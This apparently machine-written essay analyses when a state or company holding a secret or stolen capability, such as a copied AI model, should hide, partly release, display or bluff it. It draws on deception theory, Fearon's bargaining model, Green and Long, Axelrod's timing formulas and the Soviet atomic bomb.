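# How a holder of secretly acquired capability chooses to conceal, display or exaggerate it

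## What a holder of secret capability can show, and what theft changes

A state or company that secretly gains a capability must decide whether to hide it from rivals, understate it, show it as it is, or exaggerate it. Scholars of military deception and of bargaining between states have studied this choice for decades, for armies, bombs and missiles. The choice now also concerns artificial intelligence, because the most capable AI models are stored as files on a few companies' servers, and a thief can copy those files.

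Suppose a laboratory's staff find a rival company's best model on their machines. The rival does not know the model has been stolen. The laboratory has a product launch next week. Its directors could launch the older model as planned and use the stolen one only in-house. They could release a trimmed version of the stolen model under a new name, or release the whole model. They could also claim to have something even better.

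The laboratory is the holder, and an observer is anyone who tries to estimate what the laboratory has, including the company that lost the model. The holder's held capability is what it can do, and its shown capability is what observers can see it do.

### Hiding and showing

A holder conceals when it shows less capability than it has, displays when it lets observers see capability it really has, and exaggerates, or bluffs, when it makes its capability look greater than it is. Partial release is a form of concealment in which the holder shows something real but weaker, later or more restricted than what it has. A holder can also be deliberately ambiguous, which leaves observers with a wide range of estimates and no way to narrow it. AI developers practise partial release without any theft, since their best internal model is usually ahead of their best public one. The release gap is the difference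 between those two models.

The best-known way to sort such choices comes from Bell and Whaley's *Cheating and Deception* (1982). They define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and divide it into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods under each.

| Method | What the deceiver does | An example from Bell and Whaley |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Blends the thing into its background | A Soviet submarine sailed to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covered its own |
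| Repackaging (hiding) | Wraps the thing so that it passes for something else | Chinese forces in Korea gave their units lower designations, so that a corps passed for a division |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Confuses observers who already know that the thing is there | In 1944 General Patton's planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", of which one was real |
| Mimicking (showing) | Copies some traits of a real thing | At Liège in 1914 about 20,000 Germans wore the patches of five corps and passed for some 150,000 |
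| Inventing (showing) | Makes something wholly false | British officers gave a corpse a false identity and misleading papers, and let it wash up in Spain |
| Decoying (showing) | Offers a false alternative to draw attention away | A quarterback looks left and runs right |

In Bell and Whaley's terms, a laboratory that keeps the stolen model in-house is masking it, and one that releases a trimmed version under a new name is repackaging it. The Chinese corps in Korea is a close parallel to repackaging, since observers saw real soldiers but underestimated the force. Ambiguity is mostly what Bell and Whaley call dazzling. Bluffing requires mimicry or invention, and it takes more work because, on their account, showing always involves hiding, while hiding almost never involves showing. The Germans at Liège had to make it look as if they had five corps and also keep the Belgians from counting their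 troops.

Honest display isn't in the table because it deceives nobody about the capability. The scheme also doesn't cover the resources each method takes or when to prefer it. Still, Pappa and Dirie (2025) used it as the starting point for designing deceptions in computer security.

Bell and Whaley also observe that a commander usually needs an illusion to last only until a certain day, whereas a forger hopes that people will believe in the forgery for ever. If the cover for the Normandy landings had collapsed a week beforehand, the Allies would have had to call off the attack. After the landings, each further day that the Germans remained deceived helped the Allies but was no longer essential. A laboratory that hides a stolen model likewise needs to hide it only for as long as secrecy is worth more than using the model openly.

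### Why a rival discounts what it is told

Simply announcing a secret capability seldom helps its holder, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why. Fearon asks why states fight when both could avoid the damage and expense of war by agreeing beforehand on its likely result. His answer is partly that governments know things about their own strength or resolve that others cannot check, and partly that they have reasons to misrepresent those things. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It may hide its strength because disclosure would make it vulnerable or spoil a first strike, and it may hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

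In a simple model of the difficulty, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1. A takes a share *x*, and B either accepts the remaining 1 − *x* or goes to war. If A would win with probability *p*, and B would lose *c* by fighting, whoever wins, then B expects 1 − *p* − *c* from war and will accept any *x* up to *p* + *c*. When both sides know *p* and *c*, A takes exactly *p* + *c* and there is no war.

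In an invented example, B has a secret weapon. A believes that *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.1, so it demands 0.8. Because of the weapon, the true *p* is 0.5, and B will fight over any demand above 0.6. A would benefit from knowing this, because 0.6 in peace is better for it than a war worth 0.5 minus its own costs. B could tell A about the weapon, but a B with no weapon would make the same announcement, since being believed would raise its share from 0.2 to 0.4. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves that, in general, when an announcement costs nothing, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. (He sets aside the cases in which A picks its demand at random.) Economists call such an announcement cheap talk, a claim that costs the same to make whether it is true or false.

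Fearon notes limits to this result. States that deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation for truthfulness, and cheap talk does convey information in some other bargaining situations. Where it does not, a state needs a signal so expensive or risky that a weaker state might not want to send it. He lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is probably to let outsiders test its model on hard tasks, which a laboratory without the capability would fail however much it was willing to spend.

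But such proof gives something away, as Japan's position before its 1904 war with Russia illustrates. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than Russia had on Japan's, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. Fearon argues that it could not use what it knew to get one, because Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

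Japan feared a countermeasure, a step an observer takes to reduce the value of a capability it has learned of. A clandestine capability is one that loses much or all of its use once the adversary knows of it. Fearon conceded in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long later built one around the trade-off between what a holder gains and loses by showing a capability.

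His argument carries over to AI with one reservation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to a race for machines far more capable than people, but gives more weight to Fearon's other cause of war, the inability of rivals to commit themselves to a bargain. If that is right, a holder that convinced everyone of its exact strength would still not be safe, because it might have shown a frightened rival how little time was left to act.

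### One act, several audiences

The model has only one opponent. A real holder has a rival, allies, customers and a public at home, and after a theft, a victim too. These audiences do not all need to see the same thing, but the holder often cannot keep what one of them sees from the others.

In Fearon's account of July 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Berlin stood behind Austria's plans against Serbia. He was concerned about public opinion in Britain and about the Social Democrats at home, whose support he might lose if Germany looked like the aggressor. The concealment also kept this from the British Foreign Secretary, Grey, whom Bethmann had reason to want well informed about the danger. That may be why Grey did not see until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then, diplomatic and military moves had made it harder for both Austria and Germany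 to back down. Japan managed its audiences better. Britain, its recent ally, had a fairly accurate idea of the Japanese army's quality when the rest of Europe did not.

Suppose the laboratory releases the trimmed version of the stolen model at a low price. Customers learn that they can buy a good model for less, and the public at home may take it as proof that the country's engineers have caught up. A rival learns that the holder can do at least this much and has to guess at the rest. An ally who was briefed privately knows the rest and can leak it. The victim may find that the new product answers unusual questions in the same odd way as its own model.

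The holder cannot choose one level of openness that suits everyone. It can limit a briefing to a few people, but if it sells a product publicly, the observer with the most reason to inspect the product can do so.

### What theft changes

One way to take an AI model is to copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model out of its developer's sight. Another way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This copies some of the original's abilities without taking its weights, and produces a different model with its own weights. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but OpenAI objects to distillation without permission and says people connected with Chinese developers have attempted it on a large scale.

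How much capability a copier gains through distillation depends on how much of the original model's output it can see. OpenAI tested this and published the results in a note of 20 November 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The company trained two versions of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version received the teacher's exact reasoning steps, and the other received the summaries shown to ordinary users. After a first round of training, the version with the exact steps usually did better. After more training, it did better only at the largest amount of computing power tested, and the version with summaries did better at smaller amounts. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, but its mixed results fit the view that a distiller gets a partial copy whose quality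 is hard to predict. OpenAI also warns that such a copy may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards.

Taking a capability in either way gives the holder a second thing to hide, its origin. Bell and Whaley write that Soviet pilots in the Korean War carried international passports meant for stateless people, so that a captured pilot would not be identified as Russian. The aircraft were in plain view, and the papers hid only which country's pilots flew them. Provenance evidence, meaning signs in a model or its behaviour that show which model it was made from, can reveal a model's origin. Copying the exact weights should leave more of this evidence than distillation does, because the copy is identical to the original until the thief alters it.

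If the theft comes out, the holder can lose its source and its credit for the work, and it may face retaliation. Credit matters most to a company that sells to customers or to a government that wants to look advanced. The loss of the source can be abrupt. According to OpenAI figures reported by OKDIARIO, one method of recovering a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request worked on average 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026 with new ones. A thief who already has a model's weights keeps them whatever the victim does next, but may not be able to get the next model the same way.

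Access to the next model matters because stolen weights do not give their holder the skill that produced them. The laboratory in the example can run the model and probably adapt it, but that does not mean it could have trained the model or can train a successor. Its capability is therefore large today but may fall behind within months. An observer who believes the laboratory trained the model itself will credit it with a research staff it does not have. A distiller is in a somewhat different position, since it has at least had to train a model of its own.

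Theft can also change who knows the capability best. In Fearon's account, the holder knows its own strength better than anyone else does. But a victim that discovers which model the thief took knows that model better than the thief does, because it built and tested it, so the thief will find it hard to keep bluffing the victim about the model's abilities. If the victim hasn't discovered the theft, it may still believe the thief is a year behind.

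### The public record on stolen weights

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna wrote to US AI companies to ask about attempts to steal their model weights, and Reuters reported few known cases of such theft. Several security failures have become public since then, but most did not involve stolen weights.

On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some staff had long argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology relatively easily. OpenAI says it currently has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء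 الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by Vox. The same article describes how the founders of a start-up got into the internal messaging system of Anthropic, another leading US developer, in under twelve hours. A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that such internal conversations can reveal how a company trains its models, even to intruders who never obtain the weights. Those intruders would gain some of the skill without the result, the reverse of the laboratory's case. A holder with both would be much harder to tell from an honest competitor.

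Other claims go further than their evidence. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. This is one man's estimate of infiltration, and he presents theft as something the spies could do at any time. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. As worded, that finding could be true even if nobody took weights, because distillation also extracts capabilities. Meanwhile, the companies are acting as though the threat is serious, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

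A short list of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a competent thief tries to hide the theft and a victim with customers to reassure may prefer not to disclose it. As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, so any account of what such a state would show has to rest on theory and on what states did with weapons they had copied or stolen.

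## How the gains from showing weigh against the costs

A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. A state can usually solve this by revealing the weapon, because an enemy who learns of a new tank still has to face it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines clandestine capabilities, for which this solution fails. For example, the United States allegedly has ways of disabling North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic attack. If North Korea understood which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could fix them.

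A rival would have little reason to believe a bare claim, so the holder has to choose between silence, which deters nobody, and a demonstration, which may convince the rival but also help it work out a defence. Green and Long ask when a demonstration is worth that risk.

### When a state can afford to show

Most earlier scholars thought that states seldom gain by revealing secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this is less true of long rivalries in peacetime. A state that gives away a secret during a war may lose a battle, but in a rivalry that lasts for decades the battle may never come, and the state must constantly influence its rivals, its allies and its own public. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, adds that people tend to side with whoever looks likely to win, so a show of strength can help build one alliance or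 break up another.

Green and Long expect the choice to depend largely on two conditions. The first is whether the capability is unique, meaning that its holder could not replace it if it were lost. A capability can be unique in this sense even if several states have it, as long as its holder has no other way to do the same job. The second is how likely the adversary is to respond with countermeasures, which depends partly on engineering and cost and partly on whether the adversary's own institutions would accept the change. A state is more likely to signal a capability that it can duplicate and that the adversary will probably be slow to counter, and more likely to conceal one that it cannot replace and that the adversary can counter cheaply.

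The expected loss from showing a capability can be small even when only one of the two conditions favors showing it. An irreplaceable capability is at little risk if it is almost impossible to counter. If a capability is easy to counter but also easy to replace, the holder loses only the price of a replacement. In such mixed cases, the decision probably depends on how much the holder stands to gain.

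### Evidence from the Cold War

In 1983 Soviet air defences shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Airlines Flight 007 (KAL 007), and Soviet officials lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by revealing that the United States had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. According to Green and Long, the ability to pick up low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. Washington could also expect to keep listening after the disclosure, because changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its slow-moving but politically powerful Air Defence Forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

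At about the same time, the United States allegedly had a secret electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of strategic nuclear forces. It might have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets seemed able to fix the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The United States never signalled the capability, a choice Green and Long call easy and obvious.

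The contrast fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Green and Long say only that their two conditions may explain the decision on the intercepts. The political gain also differed between the cases, because revealing the intercepts publicly exposed a rival's lie, and Green and Long describe no such occasion for CANOPY WING. The known details of CANOPY WING come from East German intelligence sources, so the Soviet side had evidently learned something about a programme that Washington was trying to hide.

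Their main evidence is the hunt for Soviet submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking the ones that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviets would respond, for example by making the submarines quieter. Then a spy ring told the Soviets, who responded as the leaders had feared, and the United States needed years to recover even some of its ability to track the submarines.

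The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported the Navy's alarm when the ring came to light. Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, said the greatest potential damage was to antisubmarine warfare. Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, said the damage could last a long time because the Navy had laid listening systems on the ocean floor and meant to leave them there for years. A state cannot quickly replace such systems.

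This episode is good evidence that exposure can ruin a clandestine capability, but weaker evidence about how states choose what to reveal, because nobody in Washington chose the exposure. It also shows that a holder can misjudge how well its secret has been kept. John Walker, the Navy communications specialist who ran the ring, had started spying in the late 1960s, so the Soviets were already reading about American capabilities for much of the time that American leaders gave up the political benefits of showing them.

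American officials did reveal some of their intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) reviews official U.S. statements about attacking Soviet ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). It concludes that a reasonable analyst in Moscow would have inferred from these statements that the submarines were targets. A state can make its intentions fairly plain while hiding how well it could carry them out and by what means.

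Green and Long follow such decisions through the Cold War, when leaders on both sides repeatedly reconsidered what to reveal. According to the abstract of *Conceal or Reveal?*, the case confirms their predictions. It is harder to tell how much the Soviet withdrawal of missile submarines to "bastions" near home was a response to anything the Americans chose to show. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to sail fairly close to the American coast. Later missiles flew much further, which allowed the submarines to stay where aircraft, shore-based missiles and surface ships could protect them. Holmes attributes the withdrawal to improvements in Western antisubmarine warfare, but he also mentions an old Soviet preference for defence.

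### Costs and gains outside the theory

Green and Long treat a countermeasure as a loss to the holder, but Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that a holder may want its rival to react. A rival that spends money on defending its interior has less to spend on attacking its neighbours. Mahnken also suggests revealing obsolete projects and technological dead ends so that a competitor wastes resources on countering them. The Soviet retreat to the bastions may have benefited the West in a similar way, since aircraft and ships that guard submarines near home are not available elsewhere.

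Mahnken says leaders should consider how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will respond, and how much time and effort it would need to counter what it has seen. These questions mostly spell out Green and Long's second condition. He also asks how quickly the holder can take the next step in the competition. A state that has a successor to the capability nearly ready can accept losing the old one, even if nothing it has today could replace it.

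Holmes argues that concealing and revealing a capability are not mutually exclusive. In his view, capability means being able to do something, and a weapon is only a means to that end. A navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships from a great distance without revealing the missile's technical data. Green and Long had themselves suggested in 2017 that deception can separate a capability's effects from its mechanism, at least for a time, and they cite American stealth aircraft in the 1980s. This works only if the demonstration does not reveal the method. Anyone can watch a missile hit a ship without learning how its guidance works, but an engineer who sees his computers fail in a particular way has a good idea where to look for the cause.

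Observers can also misjudge what they see without any effort by the holder to mislead them. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships. The Soviet ships looked more formidable because missiles, guns and antennae crowded their decks, but the American ships, which stored their missiles out of sight in the hull, had far superior technology. Much of the political gain from a display comes from people who cannot judge the capability they are shown.

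Secrecy can also reduce a capability's military value. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly or fail if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe how American secrecy rules keep many officials from learning about the programmes they are supposed to plan around. Even in classified war games, organisers may tell participants only that a capability exists and will work, which one of them compared to "magic pixie dust".

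David Allison and Stephen Herzog raise a further criticism, about the spread of technology, in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), which also includes a reply by Green and Long. A rival that learns of a new kind of aircraft may build better radar to counter it, but it may also build the aircraft itself, and so may countries outside the rivalry. A state could therefore have reason to hide a capability that no one can counter, because others could copy it.

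The theory can account for copying by the main rival, since a careful assessment of the adversary would include copying among its possible responses, but not for copying by anyone else. Even a good assessment of the Soviet Union in 1983 would not have covered a third country that copied an American device ten years later. This gap matters less if the technology needs factories or skills that few countries have, and more if countries could build it with little further work once they knew it was possible.

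### Showing a capability in a crisis

Green and Long developed their argument for long periods of peace. In a crisis the holder has more to gain from revealing a capability, because a rival that learns of its strength may back down within days, but also more to lose, because the holder may need the capability just as soon. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), Jensen and three co-authors at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, modelled a crisis between an aggressor and a defender, each with incomplete information about the other's forces. They found three situations in which it is rational to reveal a secret capability.

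The paper calls one of them "reveal to substitute". It applies when a state is much stronger than its rival and the rival doesn't know it. By revealing a new weapon, the stronger state corrects the mistake without sending a fleet or fighting. This works only if the rival's intelligence services notice the weapon and draw the right conclusion, so the paper recommends that diplomats and other officials draw attention to it.

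In "reveal to reduce risk", the two sides are about equally strong, and one is taking risks it would otherwise avoid, perhaps because its leaders fear a loss at home or abroad. The other side reveals a capability to make those leaders reconsider. To choose the right signal, it needs good intelligence about them and their relations with their generals.

The remaining situation, "reveal to compensate", arises when a state has done badly in another war and observers are lowering their estimates of its strength. The state shows a new weapon to stop those estimates from falling further. Jensen and his co-authors therefore expected Russia, after its poor performance in Ukraine, to show off new capabilities more than the United States would. Such a state also has a strong incentive to bluff, and observers who know this should discount what they see.

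The CSIS report illustrates these findings with hypothetical crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, so they remain deductions that no one has checked against a set of past crises. "Reveal to reduce risk" seems the least secure of them. It assumes that leaders who are already taking reckless risks will become more careful when they see new evidence. If they instead believe their position is getting worse every month, proof of the other side's new weapon may persuade them to act sooner. The report also warns that revealing a capability under pressure can cause escalation or give the adversary time to find a countermeasure.

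### When to spend a surprise

A state that decides not to show a capability today must still decide what occasion to save it for. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats this as the same problem for double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons. All of them can surprise an enemy, but using them risks giving them away. The holder therefore wants to save them for an important occasion. If it waits too long, the enemy may discover them anyway or change in a way that makes them useless.

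Axelrod uses a dice game to show that some waiting helps, but holding out for the best occasion is worse than not waiting at all. High rolls stand for important occasions, and waiting costs money. A player who acts on every roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the best result. Waiting for a five or better lowers it to $6, and waiting for a six leads to an average loss of $3.

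Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this into a formula for cyber weapons and tools of espionage, which they call resources. In each period, say a year, the holder sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use its resource. It doesn't know what will be at stake in later years, but it knows how likely each level is. The value of the resource is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV

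where the symbols have these meanings:

- V is the expected value of having the resource, counting this year and all later ones.
- s is what is at stake this year.
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the holder will use the resource.
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold.
- G(T) is the average gain from using the resource in years when they do.
- w is the discount factor, the worth today of a gain of 1 next year.
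- S is stealth, the chance that the resource will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- P is persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it now.

The first half of the formula covers years in which the stakes are high enough. The holder collects its gain and, with probability S, still has a working resource next year. The second half covers the other years, in which the holder gains nothing but keeps the resource with the higher probability P. Since V is on both sides, Axelrod and Iliev solve for it:

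V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

The holder then chooses the threshold T that maximizes V. At that threshold, the holder is indifferent between using the resource and waiting, because the gain from using it now equals the future value that using it puts at risk, so T = w(P − S)V.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 1 − T, and the average gain from use is (1 + T)/2. Let w and P both be 0.9. If S is 0.3, so that using the resource will probably ruin it, the best threshold is about 0.44 and the resource is worth about 0.82. If S is 0.8, the best threshold falls to about 0.17 and the value rises to about 1.83. A holder uses the stealthier resource in roughly five years out of six while it works, and the less stealthy one in somewhat more than half.

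As in the dice game, a holder that sets its threshold too high can do worse than one that never waits. When S is 0.3, a holder that uses the resource at every opportunity gets a value of about 0.68, while one that waits for stakes of at least 0.8 gets about 0.60.

Greater persistence, unlike greater stealth, raises the best threshold for using the resource. If P falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while S stays at 0.3, the threshold drops from 0.44 to about 0.13. A holder that will probably lose its resource whatever it does has little reason to save it. Axelrod and Iliev expect persistence to fall when more people search for the same software flaws, because someone else is then more likely to find and report a given flaw. It also makes sense to wait longer when the stakes on rare, great occasions exceed the ordinary stakes by more.

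Axelrod and Iliev apply the formula to several real cases, including the Stuxnet worm, which damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Its makers could not count on all four staying open, so its persistence was probably low. It was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the formula, these conditions favour immediate use, which is apparently what its makers chose.

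Axelrod and Iliev's example of a mistake is China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, abruptly stopped shipping these materials, which are essential for making electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days. Afterwards Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a very persistent resource on a minor dispute and could not use it in the same way again. They were too pessimistic about reuse, because in 2025 China again restricted rare-earth exports to put pressure on the United States. The countermeasures had been slower than they expected, and Green and Long advise holders to look for this kind of slow response.

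The example also shows the formula's weak point. Axelrod and Iliev had to estimate stealth and persistence themselves, already knowing how each case had turned out. They cite data on some software flaws, including findings that attacks using unknown flaws last 312 days on average and that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers over three years. No such figures exist for a secret that only one state has ever held. A holder can use the formula to see which way to adjust its threshold, but the accuracy of any precise threshold depends on guesses about stealth and persistence.

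If a capability will not survive use, both works usually advise saving it for great occasions. Jensen and his co-authors count Axelrod among those who see little use in revealing new capabilities. But Axelrod noted an exception in 1979, for which he thanks William Harris. Suppose a secret has a 10% chance of leaking each year. Waiting for the next important event carries a less than 1% risk of a leak in a war where such events come every month, but about a 41% risk in a peace where they come every five years. A holder that expects a long peace may therefore do better to use the capability early, to influence what the other side builds and how it deploys its forces. Green and Long reached a similar conclusion about peacetime forty years later, by different reasoning.

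A holder can, however, use a capability without showing it. A spy agency can read a rival's mail for years without anyone noticing, and a laboratory can run a stolen AI model in-house. In the formula's terms, such uses have high stealth, so the holder should start them even when little is at stake. A display has low stealth because it is meant to be noticed. The holder may therefore be right to use a capability every day for years without showing it.

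### Adding the cost of exposure

Theft changes these calculations, even apart from the harm exposure would cause. A thief that lacks the skill to rebuild what it stole holds a capability that is unique in Green and Long's sense, and if the victim is also the rival, it may find a countermeasure quickly. Both favour hiding the capability. But a stolen capability that soon goes out of date has low persistence, which favours using it early.

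Exposure adds a further cost, and none of these authors includes it in a model. The following inequality, invented for illustration and not taken from their work, shows how it enters the choice. Display pays when

B ≥ kV + (q − p)E

B is the political gain from showing the capability. V is the capability's later value to the holder, as in Axelrod and Iliev's formula, but here it is held constant. k is the share of that value lost to countermeasures after a display. E is what the holder loses if the theft becomes known, which happens with probability q if the holder shows the capability and probability p if the holder hides it.

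The inequality follows from comparing two expected totals. A holder that hides the capability keeps all of V but loses E to exposure with probability p, for a total of V − pE. A holder that shows it gains B, keeps a fraction 1 − k of V, and loses E with probability q, for a total of B + (1 − k)V − qE. Showing is at least as good as hiding when the second total is no smaller than the first.

Suppose that V is 100, k is 0.3, E is 80, q is 0.5 and p is 0.1. The holder then loses 30 to countermeasures and 0.4 × 80, or 32, to the added risk of exposure, so the political gain must reach 62 to make display worthwhile. A holder that had developed the same capability honestly would need a gain of only 30. The table varies these invented numbers.

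| Situation | Loss to countermeasures | Added cost of exposure | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder developed the capability itself (k = 0.3) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Stolen, and the secret is well kept (k = 0.3, q = 0.5, p = 0.1) | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Stolen, and likely to come out anyway (k = 0.3, q = 0.5, p = 0.4) | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Stolen, and everyone already knows (k = 0.3, q = 1, p = 1) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
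| Stolen, well kept and easy to counter (k = 0.8, q = 0.5, p = 0.1) | 80 | 32 | 112 |

The exposure cost matters only to the extent that display makes exposure more likely. A thief whose secret will probably come out anyway has little reason to hide on that account. A thief already caught has none, so a public accusation that everyone believes may lead it to show the capability. If the victim gets better at recognising its own work in what the thief shows, q rises and the thief has more reason to hide. If the victim gets better at finding thefts through spies or by examining its own computer systems, q and p rise together and the thief has less reason to hide.

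The inequality also oversimplifies the choice by treating B as known, when the gain depends on whether observers believe the display. If a display would be worth 100 if believed, but has only a 50% chance of convincing observers, B is 50, which is less than 62. The holder can improve its chances by giving observers more to examine, but this also gives them more evidence of where the capability came from, so B and q tend to rise together.

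The inequality leaves out timing as well. It compares showing the capability now with never showing it, but a real holder can wait. A gain of 62 today may not be worth taking if a crisis next year would make the same display worth 200 and the secret will probably last until then. The inequality also omits partial release, in which the holder accepts a smaller B in exchange for a smaller k and perhaps a smaller q.

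Exposure may also reduce V, which the inequality holds constant. If the holder depends on its source for updates, it loses part of the capability's future value when the victim closes the leak, as well as incurring the penalty E. The rival may waste money on a poor defence, as Mahnken hopes, in which case the holder loses less by displaying the capability than kV suggests. Or the rival may decide it must strike before the holder becomes any stronger, and a holder that fears this may stay silent however large B is.

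## The Soviet bomb: hiding a capability built partly from stolen designs

On 6 November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. The Soviet Union had no bomb then and first tested one in August 1949. It did not announce the test, and when the United States did, the official Soviet news agency suggested that foreigners had noticed construction work. Stalin did not publicly acknowledge a test until October 1951.

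The Soviet government also had a theft to hide, because its spies had stolen designs from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. The United States was the main observer of the Soviet programme, and its files record what it believed at almost every step, so it is possible to compare what the Soviet government showed with what the American government concluded.

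### Molotov's claim

Molotov's words were true in one sense but misleading. Soviet designers knew in outline how to build an atomic bomb. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, wrote terms of reference in 1946 for one resembling "Fat Man", the American plutonium bomb, according to the Russian Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. But the designers did not yet have the plutonium. A listener who took "the secret" to mean the weapon itself would have overestimated Soviet capability, and Molotov could still have said that he had claimed nothing false.

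Rumors of a Soviet bomb had circulated before. In September 1946 the American embassy in Moscow received a description of tests near Chita, in eastern Siberia. Durbrow (1946), in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*, told Washington that somebody seemed to have spread the story for foreign consumption. He also reported that an agitator at a Moscow factory had claimed the country had produced a bomb, and that someone at a variety show had announced it had exploded one. Durbrow thought none of these stories had any substance.

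Molotov's claim does not seem to have led American intelligence to expect a Soviet bomb sooner. On 15 December 1947, less than six weeks later, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953 (Steury, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005). The CIA then received evidence against the claim. In July 1948 it told President Truman in a memorandum that lack of progress had seriously disturbed the "highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947 (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive).

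Fearon's model predicts that a claim like Molotov's will not be believed, because a state without a bomb could make it just as easily. The Americans were right to disbelieve him about 1947, but their own estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb was much too late.

### What the spies supplied, and who knew

Espionage saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two, according to Burr (2009), who edited a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, so it developed industries and skills that a thief of AI model weights would lack.

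The Soviet leadership hid the espionage from its own scientists as well as from foreigners. Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the project, let Khariton, the chief designer, read only selected pages of the documentation, according to Scientific Russia's *29 августа 1949 года испытали советскую ядерную бомбу*. According to the article, Soviet physicists could have built a bomb from their own ideas, but Stalin trusted Beria and his intelligence officers more than he trusted scientists. If Khariton saw only part of the material, most of the people under him can hardly have known how much of their work followed a foreign design.

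This arrangement protected the spies, because a scientist who did not know about them could not give them away. It probably also made the technical work harder, because an engineer who does not know where a figure came from cannot easily judge how far to trust it and may have to work it out again.

### The test and its detection

The Soviet Union exploded its bomb at 7 a.m. Moscow time on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in north-eastern Kazakhstan. It was the country's only bomb, and Scientific Russia reports that its builders were afraid to attach it to an aircraft. Moscow made no announcement. Soviet leaders expected the secret to last because, as Burr explains, they did not know the United States had a system for detecting nuclear tests.

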